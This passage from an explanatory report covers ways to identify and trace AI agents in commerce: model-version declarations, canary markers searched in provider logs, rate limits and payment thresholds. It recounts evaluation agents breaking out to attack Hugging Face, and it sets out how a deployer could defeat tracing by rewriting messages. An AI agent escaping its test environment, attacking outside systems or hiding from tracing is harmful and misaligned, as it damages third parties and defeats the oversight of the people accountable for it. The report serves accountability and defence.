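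The ruling may not protect Northgate. Northgate runs its agent on its own servers, so if the agent logged in to a supplier's ordering site, Northgate's computers would contact the supplier's computers directly. Ropes & Gray warn that a court could treat that arrangement differently.

Contracts are also the only way to get the model version disclosed today. The valve maker could add a term to its conditions of sale: "Any agent that places orders must declare its model version and report a change before its next order." Breaking such a term can be expensive. The data company hiQ won an appeal against LinkedIn under the anti-hacking law, but a court later found that it had breached LinkedIn's user agreement, and the case ended with $500,000 in damages and a permanent injunction against hiQ. However, the valve maker's contract is with its customer, so the customer would have to impose the same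 term on Northgate. A car manufacturer with thousands of suppliers could insist on that, but a small supplier may not be able to.

### The break-in at Hugging Face

In July 2026, agents that OpenAI was running in a cybersecurity evaluation broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration...*, by the evaluator METR (August 2026), found that about 700 agents had joined the attack. Hugging Face detected and contained it, while OpenAI separately noticed strange activity in its evaluation. *Who Owns This Agent?* (Chocron, Gressel and colleagues, 2026) reports that the source became clear only when the two investigations connected, because nothing in the traffic gave Hugging Face a standard way to identify OpenAI and ask it to intervene.

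If every request had carried a true declaration of the model version, Hugging Face could have called OpenAI immediately, but a company name and an emergency contact would have been enough for that. To stop the attack at its source, OpenAI needed to know which evaluation the agents came from, and an instance identifier would have helped it find this out much more than a version shared by hundreds of agents. The version would have been more useful afterwards, when other companies could have searched their own records for visits from the same model.

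It is also doubtful that the agents would have carried a label, since an agent that has escaped its test environment may have escaped the software that adds the label. Labels can also be forged. Chan and colleagues warn that relying too heavily on identifiers could lead to false accusations, and that investigators should not treat an identifier as conclusive evidence.

### Tracing an agent after the harm

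Chocron and colleagues propose a way to find an agent's owner using the logs that providers keep of what customers send to their models. The agent doesn't have to disclose anything. Suppose an unidentified agent floods the valve maker with fake requests for quotations.

1. The valve maker reports the problem to an authority that providers recognise, such as the police or a platform's abuse team.
2. The authority plants a marker, called a canary, in something the agent will read. Here it could be a made-up reference number such as RMA-7T4Q19 in the valve maker's reply.
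3. The authority notes when the agent read the reply, and sends the marker and a narrow time window to each participating provider.
4. Each provider searches its logs for that window. A provider that finds the marker can see which account sent it. It can warn or suspend the account, or reveal the owner if the law requires it.

When nobody tried to evade the search, it found every reference number the researchers had placed in conversations and every random code they had planted in the hacking exercises. Some web agents use a language model to condense pages before reading them, but the best visible markers still survived more than 60% of the time.

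A dishonest deployer can destroy a reference number by using software to rewrite every message before it reaches the provider. In such cases, the authority secretly picks several ordinary features, such as a mood, a topic or a habit of speech, and works them into the message. Choosing five of 30 possible features gives 142,506 combinations. The provider uses a classifier to look for conversations that contain most of the chosen features. In the table, "targeted rewriting" means that the deployer knew all the possible features, but not which the authority had chosen, and rewrote any it found.

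| Setting | Features needed | Found without evasion | Found after general rephrasing | Found after targeted rewriting | Unmarked sessions wrongly matched |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Conversations | 3 of 5 | 96.4% | 83.1% | 19.2% | 1.5% |
| Web pages | 4 of 5 | 96.9% | 96.2% | 93.9% | 10.6% |
| Hacking exercises | 4 of 5 | 96.4% | 92.9% | 71.4% | 3.6% |

The method was weakest in conversations, the setting most like a negotiation. Planting nine features helped considerably. With nine planted, targeted rewriting in one test only reduced the share found from 100% to 84.7%. The rewriting also doubled the length of the messages and lost 27% of the numbers in them, which would make a purchasing agent that handles quotations much less useful to its owner.

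Even a low error rate produces many false matches when many conversations are checked. If 10,000 conversations are under way in the time window, an error rate of 1.5% produces 150 false matches in addition to the correct one. Requiring six of nine features cuts the error rate to 0.2%, or 20 false matches, but finds only 79% of marked conversations. A second round with newly chosen features would almost eliminate the false matches if the errors were independent, but it would find the right conversation both times only 62% of the time. Chocron and colleagues therefore treat the result as a list of candidates for someone to review.

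The conversations in these tests were synthetic, the hacking exercises were purpose-built, and no provider searched its real logs. In the web and hacking tests, the marked examples were longer than the unmarked ones, which may have made them easier to find. In practice, the method would need most large providers to keep logs and answer requests. It might have worked at Hugging Face if OpenAI had searched its internal evaluations as well as its customers' accounts. A decoy file with an unusual name could have served as the marker.

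If tracing works at scale, it weakens the case for making every agent carry its owner's name at all times. It doesn't replace a version declaration, because the valve maker needs the declaration before it accepts an order.

### Rate limits and payment thresholds

Chan and colleagues suggest that services could admit agents that present no identifier but slow them down. Suppose the valve maker's website gives unidentified agents ten prices an hour. A customer who wants three quotations wouldn't notice the limit, but a competitor copying 5,000 prices would need 500 hours, or about three weeks. If the competitor connected from 50 addresses, however, it would need only ten hours. The limit should therefore apply to something that is harder to get many of, such as a verified business account.

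A rate limit puts pressure on agents that make many requests. The purchasing agent places one order a day, so Northgate would lose nothing by staying anonymous.

Requiring identification for large payments suits this case better. Chan and colleagues point out that governments already require identity checks for some financial transactions and could make banks ask agents for identifiers too. An agent could evade a $10,000 threshold by splitting an $18,000 order into two of $9,000, so the rule should count a customer's total over a week or a month. It should also state that the identifier must include the model version, or deployers will supply only a company name.

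Chan and colleagues also suggest requiring identifiers from agents that contact people. For example, a telephone company could require one before letting an agent make calls. People can get around any such rule by borrowing an identifier or by having someone else's approved agent make a purchase for them.

A seller can offer a reward instead, but probably only a small one. In the earlier market where 60% of agents ran the reliable version A, knowing the version was worth 0.8 per agent to the valve maker. If it gave a discount to every agent that proved it ran A, it would break even at a discount of 0.8 ÷ 0.6, or about 1.33 per order. If it could ask for deposits, knowing the version would be worth only 0.45 per agent, and the largest discount it could afford would fall to 0.75. Neither discount covers the disclosure cost of 1.5 per order assumed earlier, so discounts will work only if disclosure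 is cheaper than that. In markets where sellers refuse every agent whose version they don't know, being able to trade at all is a much larger reward.

### The precedent of HTTPS

HTTPS, the encrypted version of the web's basic protocol, became normal without a central authority enforcing it. Chan and colleagues credit awareness of its security benefits and pressure from browsers, search engines and other organisations. Browsers warned people before they visited a site without a valid certificate, so the site's owner risked losing visitors. Let's Encrypt, a service that issues certificates automatically, removed most of the work for small sites.

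Sellers' order software could play the browser's role by showing "model version not declared" next to an order and holding large orders until a person approves them. This would be better than leaving it to individual staff, who may well ignore a warning, as internet users sometimes do.

A browser can quickly check a website's certificate because the site proves that it holds the matching key. For an agent on a closed model, the seller's software can check that Northgate signed the declaration, but not that the declaration is true. The comparison with web certificates therefore works much better for the deployer's identity than for the model version. If sellers' software rewarded any declaration, it would encourage false ones. Sellers could instead require a signed identity first, and give weight to the declared version only when an auditor or a hardware report supports it.

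A few companies also controlled the browsers that most people used. No small group of companies yet controls the software that receives agents' orders, though the payment networks hold a position close to the one browsers held.

### Small deployers and people who run their own agents

Any requirement costs small deployers more per order. If an annual audit costs $5,000, it adds 50 cents to each order for a company whose agents place 10,000 orders a year, and $100 for one whose agents place 50.

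A person who runs an open-weight model on a home computer has no deployer to issue an identifier. Chan and colleagues warn that if services required one, these people would be locked out or forced to use a company's agent. They suggest a service, similar to Let's Encrypt, that would work with the software that runs the model and let people request identifiers and attach them to their agents. The service could identify the version by hashing the weights, and a seller could match the hash to a published model. The computer's owner could still falsify the hash, since few home computers can produce the hardware evidence that a rented server can.

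Tracing doesn't cover these agents either, because no provider has logs of what their models read. A government ban on anonymous agents would mostly affect people who obey it. Limits based on what an agent does would be fairer. The valve maker could accept a prepaid $200 order from any agent, and ask for a company name and model version only before it cuts metal for a special order on credit.
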